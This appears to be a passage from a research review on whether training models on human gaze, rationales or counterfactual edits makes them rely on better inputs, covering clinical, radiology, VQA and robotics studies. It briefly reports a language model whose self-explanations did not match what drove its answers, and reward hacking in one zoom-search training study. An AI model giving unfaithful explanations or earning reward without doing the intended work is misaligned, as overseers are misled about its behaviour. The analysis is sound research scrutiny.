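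Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, its answer was to swerve into the four men.

Training can improve such reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) found that language models could state with some accuracy the weights they had learned to give to different attributes, and that practice made them more accurate, including on other decisions. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) built the test into the reward. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question. The model earned 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed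 its answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. In two small models, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and it reached 0.69 on types of question not in the training data. Models trained on one kind of insertion mostly did not become more accurate about the other. The reward also depends only on the report, so a model that truthfully says it admitted a patient because of the ambulance earns 1 even if it continues to rely on the ambulance.

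## Do models trained on where people look come to rely on better inputs?

Researchers have trained models on records of where people looked in patient files, X-rays and photographs. Many of these models became more accurate, or learned to predict where people would look. Few of the studies changed the inputs to find out what the models relied on. Where researchers ran good controls, part of the improvement, and in one case all of it, came from something other than the information about where people had looked.

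### Predicting which items a doctor will want

In *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh tested whether gaze could replace the slower method of labelling data by hand. They asked 11 critical care physicians to review patients with kidney or respiratory failure and prepare to present them at morning rounds. Each physician first read a patient's record as it stood at 8 a.m. on one day. The next 24 hours of data then appeared, and an eye tracker recorded the physician's gaze while they prepared. Finally, a checkbox appeared beside every item, and the physician ticked those relevant to the presentation.

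The eye tracker was a cheap device made for computer games that took about 60 measurements a second. It recorded where on the screen a physician was looking but not what was displayed there, which changed as the physician scrolled. The software therefore also recorded where every item was at each moment, and the researchers matched the two records by time. An item was a whole series, such as all of a patient's blood glucose results. It counted as viewed if the physician looked at it for at least 250 milliseconds, about the average length of a fixation in reading.

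The physicians reviewed 178 cases. The researchers discarded 44 because the tracking was incomplete or the physician had skipped the ticking, which left 134. They then trained separate models for each item to predict from the patient's data whether a physician would want to see it. For 68 items, they had enough examples to train two models, one on gaze and one on ticks.

To test the models, 12 physicians, five of whom had also supplied training data, ticked items for 18 new patients. Each patient had four reviewers, and 68 of the 72 reviews were usable. The models' AUROCs did not differ significantly across these 68 reviews (*P* = 0.40). The model trained on ticks was significantly better for 14 items and the model trained on gaze for eight.

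This is weak evidence that gaze is as good as ticks, because most of the models predicted poorly. In the published results, the median AUROC is about 0.53 for both sets, and guessing would score 0.5. Of the 68 models in each set, 27 of those trained on ticks and 28 of those trained on gaze scored below 0.5. Scores for rare items were also very noisy. Physicians had ticked aspirin and troponin, a blood test for heart damage, in only three test cases each. The scores for aspirin were 0.72 with ticks and 0.12 with gaze, and those for troponin were 0.71 and 1.00. The researchers blame the small training set, and their earlier work found that more cases improved such models. The test also favoured the models trained on ticks, because both sets were scored against ticks. Gaze may well be a good substitute, but showing that would take a much larger study.

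The study measured how well models predict ticks. A tick marks what a physician thinks is relevant to a presentation, which may differ from what the physician used to decide on treatment. The researchers did not test whether the display improves care or saves time, or examine which patient data the models relied on. They warn that an imperfect display could add work, because physicians would have to check the items it left out.

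### Learning from hospital access logs

An eye tracker works only while the doctor's head is within range, but hospitals already log which notes their staff open. *Conceptualizing Machine Learning for Dynamic Information Retrieval of Electronic Health Record Notes* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used two months of these logs, covering 6,514 visits to the emergency department of a large teaching hospital. The record system saved each new note several times as clinicians wrote it, so the researchers could match the text clinicians added between two saves with the older notes they opened in that time.

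They trained a logistic regression to predict which older notes a clinician would open before the next save. The data contained about 1.6 million examples, each pairing a moment with a note available at that moment. Clinicians had opened the note in about 1.5% of them.

| Information given to the model | AUROC, all notes | AUROC without the five newest notes |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's main complaint | 0.581 | not reported |
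| Whether the note is among the ten newest | 0.852 | not reported |
| Facts about the note, such as its age, type and department | 0.962 | 0.906 |
| The same facts, with the words of the note and the draft | 0.963 | 0.916 |

The words added almost nothing. The model had mainly learned that clinicians open recent notes and notes that someone has already opened during the visit. Without the five newest notes, it still ranked the others well, but at its normal cut-off it identified only 3.7% of the notes that clinicians opened. If the record system lists the newest notes first, clinicians may open them partly because they are at the top of the list.

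Jiang and colleagues use opened notes as a proxy for relevant ones, but acknowledge that a doctor may open a note and discard it after a quick look. As a check, two doctors read the files of five patients and said which notes they found helpful. In 20 of the 21 cases where a doctor judged a note directly helpful, it was among the model's top ten. The exception was an infectious-disease note that one doctor looked for because he knew that department wrote thorough notes.

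The two doctors sometimes opened the same note but used it differently. For a patient who needed a psychiatric evaluation, both read a psychology note from six months earlier. The internal medicine specialist called it directly helpful. The emergency physician said it gave some context but did not change his decision. A model trained on the log would treat the two openings the same.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that such a system can help clinicians find information more efficiently. But the two doctors read the files without it, and the study does not compare search times with and without the system.

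The drafts may be a better guide to which notes clinicians used than the record of which notes they opened. On average, 52% of the words that clinicians added to a draft also appeared in the notes they had opened since the last save, but only 12% of the two-word sequences did. Many of the shared words were probably common ones, so 52% overstates how much clinicians copied. Even so, a researcher could train a model to predict which notes contribute text to the draft. This target would exclude notes that a clinician opened but ignored.

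*Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (2026) proposes training one general model on the whole log and adapting it to many tasks. Researchers have already used such logs to predict which patients will deteriorate or go home the next day. Models that make these predictions have the same weakness as the models that used hospital charges to predict deaths, because the log reflects what staff already suspect.

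### Gaze in X-ray models

Radiology is a natural place to train on gaze, because most of the evidence is in one picture and shortcuts such as the marks of a particular hospital are a known danger. An early attempt shows why predicting gaze is not enough. Karargyris and Moradi (2021) trained a network to classify chest X-rays and also to map where radiologists had looked. *Improving Disease Classification Performance and Explainability of Deep Learning Models in Radiology* (2022) reports that the network drew the gaze maps well, but that heat maps of the areas behind its classifications did not overlap well with the gaze. The network had apparently learned where radiologists look without basing its classifications on those areas.

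*Follow My Eye* (2022) trained networks to produce heat maps that matched radiologists' gaze. This improved accuracy in three widely used types of network. In one experiment with 400 training images and 100 gaze maps, it also seemed to make the network less likely to overfit, meaning to memorise its training images. The heat maps became more tightly focused on the abnormality, which the paper presents as proof that gaze improved the network's ability to locate it. That conclusion is too strong, because the training directly rewarded the network for producing such maps. The gain in accuracy also doesn't show that the content of the gaze mattered, since any extra loss term can reduce overfitting.

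Newer systems use gaze in more elaborate ways. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Diagnostic Trace*, built a network that learns from eye-tracker or mouse data. For mouse data, they blur the places where the pointer paused into a map of attention. One part of the network learns to predict this map for a new X-ray. Another part uses the predicted map to select which regions of the X-ray to connect when making a diagnosis.

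The network was 88.4% accurate on a public set of X-rays with gaze data, where several ordinary networks scored between 83.2% and 84.4%. On a tuberculosis set recorded with a mouse, it reached 92.4%. Its attention maps agreed closely with radiologists' gaze, but it had learned to produce them from gaze data. The network also differs from the ordinary ones in design, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gain came from gaze.

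In *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, GazeX, to write reports on chest X-rays and answer questions about them. GazeX first learned where five radiologists looked for each finding, and in what order, from recordings of their eye movements. Its predicted gaze positions correlated with the real ones at about 0.63, both horizontally and vertically. The model it was built on, which the researchers had also trained to locate the areas radiologists looked at, reached 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically.

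GazeX's attention maps had a similarity of 0.89 with those of two of the radiologists, on a scale where 1 is identical. Some of this agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the radiologists spent most of their time on the centre of the picture, where the heart and lungs are, and their maps closely resembled one another. A single average map, used for every patient, might therefore score well too. The radiologists' gaze is also more like a rationale than a record of a search, since they described their findings while the tracker was running and may have looked at an abnormality because they were already describing it.

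Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the gaze training one at a time. Each removal made the model less accurate, especially when it no longer learned the path of the gaze or how one look depended on the last. This is better evidence that the gaze training helped than a comparison with a different network. But each removal took away a training task that might have been useful even with another patient's gaze. Training on gaze shuffled between patients would test this. Lee and colleagues have not yet measured whether radiologists miss fewer findings when they use GazeX.

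A researcher could test what these models rely on by blurring the part of the lung that contains the finding, or pasting another hospital's marker into a corner, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Accuracy and agreement with gaze are not enough to show this. EG-ViT, an older method that Wu and colleagues describe, uses gaze to mask irrelevant background, which helps keep the model from relying on it. But the mask could also remove something that the radiologist noticed in peripheral vision.

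In games, driving and robotics, researchers can partly test what a model relies on by letting it act, because a model that relies on something like the brake light will perform badly. So for the gaze-trained robot model described earlier, completing more tasks would be better evidence that it relies on better inputs than matching human gaze more closely would be, especially if training on real gaze also worked better than training on the control targets used in *GazeAct*.

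### When random maps work as well

The main objection to training on human attention comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. The model can often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, if most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, it can answer "yellow" to a question about a banana's color without using the picture. To expose this, researchers built the VQA-CP dataset, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test.

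*Taking a HINT* (2019) introduced HINT, which uses human attention maps to make models rely on the picture. People made the maps by answering everyday questions about blurred pictures, using a mouse to sharpen the parts they needed. This took no professional expertise. HINT ranks the regions of each picture by human attention, and separately by how strongly they affect the model's score for the right answer. It then penalises the model when the two rankings differ. Human maps were available for only 6% of the data, and maps for 1.5% were enough to improve performance by 5%.

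In the experiment with random regions mentioned earlier, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, 2020) retrained HINT with the wrong maps. In one version they reversed the human maps, so the model had to focus on the regions people had ignored.

| Training | Training accuracy, VQA-CP | Test accuracy, VQA-CP | Accuracy on a dataset with unchanged answers |
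|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, reversed maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random maps | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| No maps, but a penalty on every answer for 1% of questions | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

All the maps improved the test result by about eight points, with no significant differences between them. The models trained on human maps and on random maps were also both right or both wrong on 91% of the test questions. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the fall in training accuracy. They argue that any of these penalties makes the model less likely to give the answers that were common in training, which helps when the common answers have changed and hurts when they have not. The last row supports this explanation, since that method uses no information about where to look.

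With the human maps, the region that most influenced a correct answer was one of the three most relevant regions more often than with the other maps, but still for only 30% of correct answers. Human attention may therefore have slightly improved what the model relied on without measurably improving its test accuracy. A study that reports only accuracy could miss such an effect, or credit human attention with a gain that random maps would also have produced.

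*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) repeated the random-map control with a method that uses the maps more fully. The model is trained to give the right answer from the important regions alone and to have low confidence when given only unimportant ones. Training also penalizes sensitivity to unimportant regions and differences between the model's own importance scores and the maps. The table gives accuracy on tests where the common answers differ from those in training.

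| Training | Computer-generated scenes | Photographs, maps from scene descriptions | Photographs, human attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Hiding random regions, no maps | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS, correct maps | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random maps | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

With random maps, VisFIS did worse than ordinary training, so the content of the maps mattered. But only the last column uses records of human attention. In the other two, the researchers worked out the important regions from the known contents of the scene, which gives a much cleaner signal than a person's search. Training with human maps scored 1.9 points higher than the best training without maps. HINT scored 27.4% in that column, no better than ordinary training.

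Ying and colleagues also tested reliance in the generated scenes by keeping the important regions and varying which unimportant ones the model could see. The answer stayed the same 78% of the time with ordinary training, 92% with VisFIS, and 93% with training that hid random regions, which needs no maps. When the models saw only the important regions, accuracy was 49% with ordinary training, 77% with VisFIS and 74% with random hiding. Most of the improvement in reliance on these two measures therefore did not require anyone to mark what was important.

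Another result from Ying and colleagues bears on the X-ray studies that report agreement between attention maps and gaze. In the generated scenes, they compared each model's importance scores with the correct regions and ran deletion tests to see whether the scores reflected what the model used. When the scores passed these tests, a model whose scores closely matched the correct regions had about a 90% chance of answering correctly, compared with about 12.5% when the match was very poor. When the scores failed the tests, the match had essentially no relationship with accuracy. So if nobody has tested whether an attention map reflects what the model uses, its resemblance to a radiologist's gaze is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

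*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* criticizes earlier tests for marking many irrelevant objects as relevant and for leaving relevant objects out of the model's input. Only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant objects, because object-detection software had missed or misnamed some. The researchers therefore added the missing objects during training and used more accurate maps. On a test with changed answers, accuracy rose from 45.4% without maps to 46.5% with HINT and 48.7% with VisFIS. On questions where the test input was also complete, it rose from 62.5% to 64.2% with HINT and 68.8% with VisFIS.

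These figures support training on accurate maps of the relevant objects, but again the maps came from scene descriptions. When the researchers tried the same approach with human attention maps, they found no consistent benefit. They caution that the conditions were less favourable because the questions needed more common sense and the object labels were much sparser. The comparisons are also with models trained without maps rather than models trained on random maps, so they alone do not answer Shrestha and colleagues' objection.

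### Rewarding a search that resembles a person's

The most thorough recent test, *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), uses both where a person looked and in what order. The researchers trained models to answer questions about very detailed photographs, such as what is written on a small sign. The models could enlarge part of the picture up to six times before answering. One annotator searched the pictures for 1,104 of the training questions, spending about a minute and a half on each. Software logged the pointer's movements, pauses and zooms, and the annotator marked the region that contained the evidence. The researchers then turned each log into a short text listing the regions the annotator inspected and what each one revealed.

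The model never sees this text. A separate model, the judge, reads it and scores the trained model's search from 0 to 1 on five points. These include whether the search followed the question, whether it found enough evidence, and whether each step made progress. The judge does not require the model to copy the annotator's steps. The reward is:

reward = answer correctness × process score

Correctness is 0 or 1, so a wrong answer gets no reward however good the search. For each question, the model makes eight attempts and learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the average of the eight. If all eight answers are right and only correctness counts, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If the process score also counts, and two of the searches score 0.9 and the other six score 0.6, the average is 0.675 and training makes the two better searches more likely.

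Chen and colleagues tested four models on six sets of questions. All four had higher average scores when trained with human traces than when trained on correctness alone, by 2.5 to 10.3 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model that the researchers also used for their controls, gained the most.

| Reward for Qwen3-VL-4B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 33.98% |
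| Also a fixed bonus for each new region enlarged | 35.72% |
| Also a process score, with no trace for the judge | 36.41% |
| Also a score for covering the region the annotator marked | 38.61% |
| Also a process score, using a path written by a model that knew the answer | 39.85% |
| Also a process score, using the human trace | 44.26% |
| Also a process score, using the human trace for a different question | 28.63% |

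The shuffled control in the last row shows that the match between trace and picture matters. But comparing against it exaggerates how much a human trace helps. A random attention map adds noise, whereas a trace for another picture can lead the judge to mark down good searches. With shuffled traces, the model did worse than with no process score at all. Fairer estimates are the gains of 7.85 points over the judge without a trace and 4.41 points over the path written by a model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the human traces did better because they include dead ends, which help the judge tell sensible exploration from aimless repetition. Removing the dead ends from the human traces would test this.

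Part of the main result also comes from a poor starting point. Before this training, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 40.07% of the questions correctly without enlarging anything. The researchers then trained it on recorded searches to use the zoom tool, and its accuracy fell to 31.36%. Training on correctness alone did not recover the loss. After a gentler form of this preparation, accuracy was 39.84%, and it rose to 43.15% with correctness alone and 49.02% with human traces. The traces' advantage over correctness alone fell from 10.28 points to 5.87, which is still substantial.

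Human traces also seemed to make later training more effective. In a separate experiment, the researchers used 400 questions to train one copy of the model with traces and another on correctness alone. Both copies then trained on 600 more questions with correctness as the only reward. Over three runs, the second stage added an average of 5.83 points to the copy first trained with traces and 0.88 to the other. If this holds for other tasks, a developer might need human traces only at the beginning of training.

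On the hardest set of questions, training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 6.60% to 8.49%, while the judged quality of the searches behind correct answers fell from 71.54% to 65.56%. Chen and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers want. The model may have learned to guess, but the drop in quality could easily be due to chance. The percentages fit a set of 106 questions, which would mean that the quality averages cover the searches behind only seven correct answers before training and nine after. Over all six sets, the judged quality barely changed (81.99% before and 82.08% after).

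Another weakness of the quality scores is that they come from the same judge that supplied the reward in training. A model trained on that reward should score well even if a person would not think its searches were better. The average rose to 84.77% with human traces, and people who did not know how each model had been trained could check this gain by rating a sample. The accuracy results are less exposed to this problem because every model's answers went through the same check against the correct answer.

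The traces also come from one person looking for signs, flags and similar details in photographs, a task that needs patience more than professional knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they added traces, from 36.62% with 200 to 44.26% with all 1,104. But more traces from the same person would not show whether the method works when two experts search the same file differently, as the two doctors did with the emergency patients' notes.

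Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and judged search quality, but they did not test what the trained model relied on. A model that enlarges the right sign and then names the right word has probably read it, but it could have guessed the word from the rest of the scene. To check, a researcher could replace the word on the sign, leave the rest of the picture unchanged, and see whether the model's answer changes to the new word.

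## Do models trained on stated reasons and altered cases rely on better inputs?

Researchers who record where someone looked still have to guess which cues mattered. People can instead mark the words that justify a label, or edit a case until its correct label changes. Training a model on these marks or edits can make it rely less on a shortcut, but mostly when people marked or changed the right cues. On some tasks, training on the same number of ordinary labelled cases has worked as well. Most of the evidence comes from crowd workers, students and the researchers themselves, on tasks such as judging film reviews.

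### Marking the reasons for a label

*Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) introduced training on rationales. One author read 1,800 film reviews and highlighted phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, about 8.6 phrases per review. Each review was already labelled positive or negative, so the annotator was justifying a known answer rather than recording how they reached one.

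For each marked phrase, software made a copy of the review without it. Training then pushed the model, a simple classifier based on which words appear, to be more confident about the original than about the copy. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on 200 other reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. A model trained only on the marked phrases did worse than one trained on whole reviews, so the unmarked text was useful too. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain does not show that the model had stopped using any shortcuts.

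Four other readers, two paid students and two researchers on the project, marked a further sample. Two of these readers sometimes marked the same phrase, such as a remark that a film comes together despite its flaws, as evidence for opposite labels. The Stockholm doctors likewise treated smoking as evidence for opposite conclusions. A mark therefore shows which text the reader used as evidence, but not which label the reader thinks it supports.

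The marks may not need to come from a person. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that software-generated marks helped as much as human ones. This resembles the result with random attention maps, but software can pick out real opinion words, which random marks would mostly miss.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) report in *What to Learn, and How* that most later attempts to train on rationales did not raise accuracy significantly. They tested three tasks that need no professional expertise: answering questions about a passage (MultiRC), checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI). In the standard method, one part of the model learns to predict which parts of the text people marked as reasons, and another part answers using only the predicted text.

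| Training | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Standard method | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best method | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

The standard method lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks. One reason is that missing a relevant word does more harm than including an irrelevant one. On MultiRC, a model that saw only the sentences people had marked was right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the full passage. It lost this advantage once about 40% of the marked words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. The best method therefore rewards the model for finding all the marked words, even if it includes others, and also lets it read the unmarked text.

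Some human marks are also incomplete. For the claim that Legendary Entertainment belongs to Warner Bros., the annotator did not mark the sentence saying the company belongs to the Wanda Group. On MultiRC, 26% of the marks led the model to a wrong answer, and in about a quarter of those cases it would have answered correctly from the full passage. Carton and colleagues tried ignoring such marks during training, but this did not help, possibly because the model then had less to learn from.

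The best method's gains are somewhat uncertain because its improvement on E-SNLI was not statistically significant, and on the other two tasks it was the best of 72 variants. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the model relies on the marked words, since it can still read the unmarked text.

Marks can even create a new shortcut. The E-SNLI annotators had different instructions for explaining different labels. A model trained and tested on texts cut down to the marked words labeled almost all of them correctly, probably because the pattern of marks revealed the label. Similarly, if doctors marked three cues whenever they admitted a patient and one whenever they sent a patient home, a model could learn to count the marks.

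*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that people preferred a model's explanations when its attention had been trained on words that people had marked. As with saliency maps, a convincing explanation does not show that the model relies on the highlighted words.

Experts can mark text as part of their normal work. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) used highlights by data oncology specialists, who manually check about 10% of the cancer pathology reports that software has coded. The 99,125 highlights, in 89,718 reports, concerned where in the body the cancer began. The researchers added each highlight to the training data as a separate short example. This shows the model which words go with which cancer site, but doesn't penalise it for relying on irrelevant text in the full reports.

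### Editing a case to change its label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers in the United States to edit film reviews so that negative reviews became positive and positive ones became negative. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Each edited review is an altered case in which the relevant cues have changed and the rest, such as the film's genre, has stayed the same. The study produced 2,440 pairs of reviews and a separate set of edited sentence pairs, and 518 workers contributed to the two sets.

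The table shows each model's accuracy on original reviews, then on edited ones. The models range from two simple word-based classifiers (SVM and Naive Bayes) to BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

| Model | Trained on 1,707 originals | Trained on 1,707 edits | Trained on both | Trained on about 3,400 originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0% / 51.0% | 58.3% / 91.2% | 83.7% / 87.3% | 85.1% / 54.3% |
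| Naive Bayes | 74.9% / 47.3% | 50.9% / 88.7% | 86.1% / 91.2% | 82.4% / 48.2% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% / 55.7% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 80.4% / 59.6% |
| ELMo | 81.9% / 66.7% | 63.8% / 82.0% | 85.0% / 92.0% | 82.4% / 61.1% |
| BERT | 87.4% / 82.2% | 80.4% / 90.8% | 88.5% / 95.1% | 90.2% / 86.1% |

The SVM trained on originals did no better than guessing on the edited reviews, so it must often have given the same answer before and after an edit that reversed the opinion. It had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Editors had no reason to change such words, so the words appear with both labels in the combined data and no longer predict either. BERT lost far less accuracy on edited reviews, perhaps because its pretraining included texts in which these patterns did not hold.

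Some of the gain on edited reviews may come from learning the editors' habits, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Results on unedited texts are more convincing. Kaushik and colleagues tested the models on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Training on originals and edits beat training on the same number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons, and BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points. Testing directly whether a model still relies on genre would require changing a review's genre without changing its opinion.

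### Edits that leave relevant cues unchanged

The results were worse for language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on 8,300 of Kaushik and colleagues' sentence pairs, of which 1,700 were originals and the rest were edits. On sentences from other sources, this model did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs.

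The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. On one test, which added the words "and false is not true" to every second sentence, training with the edits gave worse results than training on the originals alone.

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*: edits teach a model to rely on the cues that editors changed, and can teach it to ignore relevant cues that they left alone. The invented doctor admits patients only if both the blood test and the heart tracing are abnormal. Suppose an editor copies the records of 100 admitted patients and changes the blood test to normal in each copy, so that the doctor would send those patients home. The tracing is abnormal in all 200 records, so a model can fit them perfectly from the blood test alone.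 A model that does so will admit a patient with an abnormal blood test and a normal tracing, whom the doctor would send home. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that incomplete edits can be worse than no edits.

They tested this by sorting the language-inference edits by type and training RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples. The columns show accuracy on different types of edit.

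| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75% | 75% | 74% | 69% |
| Replaced words | 80% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Inserted words | 68% | 79% | 66% | 55% |
| Replaced phrases | 77% | 76% | 71% | 67% |

Training on replaced or inserted words helped with the same type of edit but lowered accuracy on the other three types shown. Training on replaced phrases did better, perhaps because such edits cover many kinds of change. But on a set of yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested.

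Editors can also strengthen a shortcut in the data. In ordinary language-inference data, a word such as "not" in the second sentence often signals a contradiction, because adding a negation is an easy way for annotators to write one. Editors also used negation this way, so it was even more strongly linked to contradiction in the edited data. On pairs with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 56% after training with edits and 63% after training on ordinary pairs.

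Models did better on sentences from other sources when Joshi and He used more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed. But collecting more edits did not add variety fast enough, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data gave better results. Edits also helped stronger models less. BERT scored slightly higher with edits than without them (60.2% vs. 59.7%), but RoBERTa, the stronger model, scored lower (70.0% vs. 73.8%).

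Later researchers have tried to improve the edits or the training. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues had a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings the rewrites worked better than hand-made edits. *PairCFR* (2024) uses contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing each original with its edited copies. But it uses the edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected, so the data still omit changes those editors did not think of.

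Language models in 2026 are far stronger than RoBERTa. If the trend from BERT to RoBERTa has continued, edits like those crowd workers made in 2019 would add little to their training. Edits remain useful as tests, as Huang and colleagues also argue. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues used pairs of similar cases to test language models' explanations.

### The cost of marks, edits and plain labels

Zaidan and colleagues timed their four readers. Three took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to label a review and mark their reasons as to label it alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. If marking reasons doubles the time, 800 reviews with marked reasons take as long as 1,600 with labels alone.

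| Training reviews | Approximate cost, in plain labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 800, none marked | 800 | 86.9% |
| 800, half marked | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800, all marked | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| 1,600, none marked | 1,600 | 88.5% |

Marking reasons in half the reviews was the most efficient option, since it gave accuracy 0.7 points higher than 1,600 plain labels in about three quarters of the time. That difference is small on a test of 200 reviews, and the time saving would disappear for the reader who took 4.5 times as long when marking reasons.

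Editing a review took about as long as labelling three to eleven reviews, although the two tasks were done by different people on different reviews. Kaushik and colleagues' workers spent about five minutes on each edited review and received $0.65 for it. Zaidan and colleagues' readers took between half a minute and 1.7 minutes to label a review.

BERT's results give a rough idea of how much that time improves accuracy. Training on 1,707 original reviews and the same number of edited ones gave 88.5% accuracy on originals and 95.1% on edited reviews. Training on 19,000 originals instead, with about ten extra labels in place of each edit, gave 93.2% and 88.3%. For the time spent, plain labels therefore helped more on ordinary reviews, while edits helped more on reviews where only the opinion had changed. For language inference, Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing an example takes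 about as long as writing a new one, so edits had no clear advantage on that task.

The balance between marks and edits could be different for experts. A doctor who has spent ten minutes reading a file might need only one more to mark the reasons for a decision, so marking would add proportionally much less time than it did for film reviews. Editing could take much longer, because the doctor would have to change every mention of a test result to keep the file consistent.

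### Asking users what a robot should ignore

A robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs may fail when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner knows whether the material should matter, but can't easily tell that it caused the failure. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) separates the question of what caused the failure from the question of whether it should matter.

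The owner demonstrates what the robot should have done. Software then looks for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot act that way, such as making the mug ceramic. This altered case tests what the robot relies on. The owner watches the robot succeed in the altered scene and says whether the changed feature should matter. If it should not, the software makes copies of the demonstration with every other version of that feature and trains the robot on them.

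Twenty people aged 18 to 35, about a quarter of them with a technical background, tried this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on three simulated tasks: moving to a target, getting through a locked door, and placing objects with a robot arm. Each person judged 12 failures, first after watching only the failure and again after seeing the altered scene. On all three tasks, they identified the cause significantly more often with the altered scene. In a pilot study without altered scenes, none of five people did better than chance. However, the altered scene largely reveals the cause, and participants always saw it on their second attempt.

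Participants' judgments of relevance are more informative, because software can't supply them. When the changed feature mattered to the goal, participants said so 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, their answers would have trained the robot to ignore a feature it needed. The researchers also assigned the goals, so participants were interpreting an instruction rather than reporting their own preferences.

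More accurate feedback led to better performance after retraining, but Peng and colleagues simulated this step. They varied the right feature as often as participants had identified it, and a random feature the rest of the time, rather than training a robot on each person's answers.

### Preferences with reasons attached

A reward model usually learns only from people's choices between two options, and a choice does not say which difference between the options mattered.

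Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also ask people which features were important to a choice, and treat any feature people don't mention as irrelevant to it. If someone prefers mushroom A to mushroom B because of its colour, they should still prefer A if the two mushrooms swapped weights, so software can add that altered pair to the training data without asking again. If each mushroom has six features and the person mentions one, swapping different combinations of the other five can produce up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra pairs from a single choice.

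The researchers divided 36 crowd workers into three groups of 12. One group only chose between mushrooms. Another also said which mushroom was better on each feature, and the third did both and also described the features that mattered. For the same number of choices, the third group's answers produced the most accurate reward models, especially when only one feature mattered. This group did not take significantly longer than the group that only made choices, but with 12 people per group, the study would probably have missed any difference smaller than about one standard deviation.

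The workers had also been told how much each feature was worth and taught to calculate a score. The experiment therefore shows that correct reasons help a model learn, but not that people can give correct reasons for their own preferences. The same applies to a second test, which used people's written descriptions of assigned flight preferences.

It is risky to assume that features an expert doesn't mention are irrelevant, because a comment such as "grey and sweating" may leave out other cues the doctor used. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values in the pair the person saw, rather than assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

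Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, let people give a reason in ordinary language. In their example, someone teaching a robot to pick up a box always prefers a large red one to a small blue one. The choices don't reveal whether size or colour matters, but the reason "because it picks up the large box" does. A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, *ψ*, and another network turns the robot's behaviour into a list of the same length, *φ*. The part of *φ* that matches the reason is:

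*φ*_reason = (*φ* · *ψ* / ‖*ψ*‖²) *ψ*

Training pushes the model to explain the preference mainly by this part rather than by the remainder.

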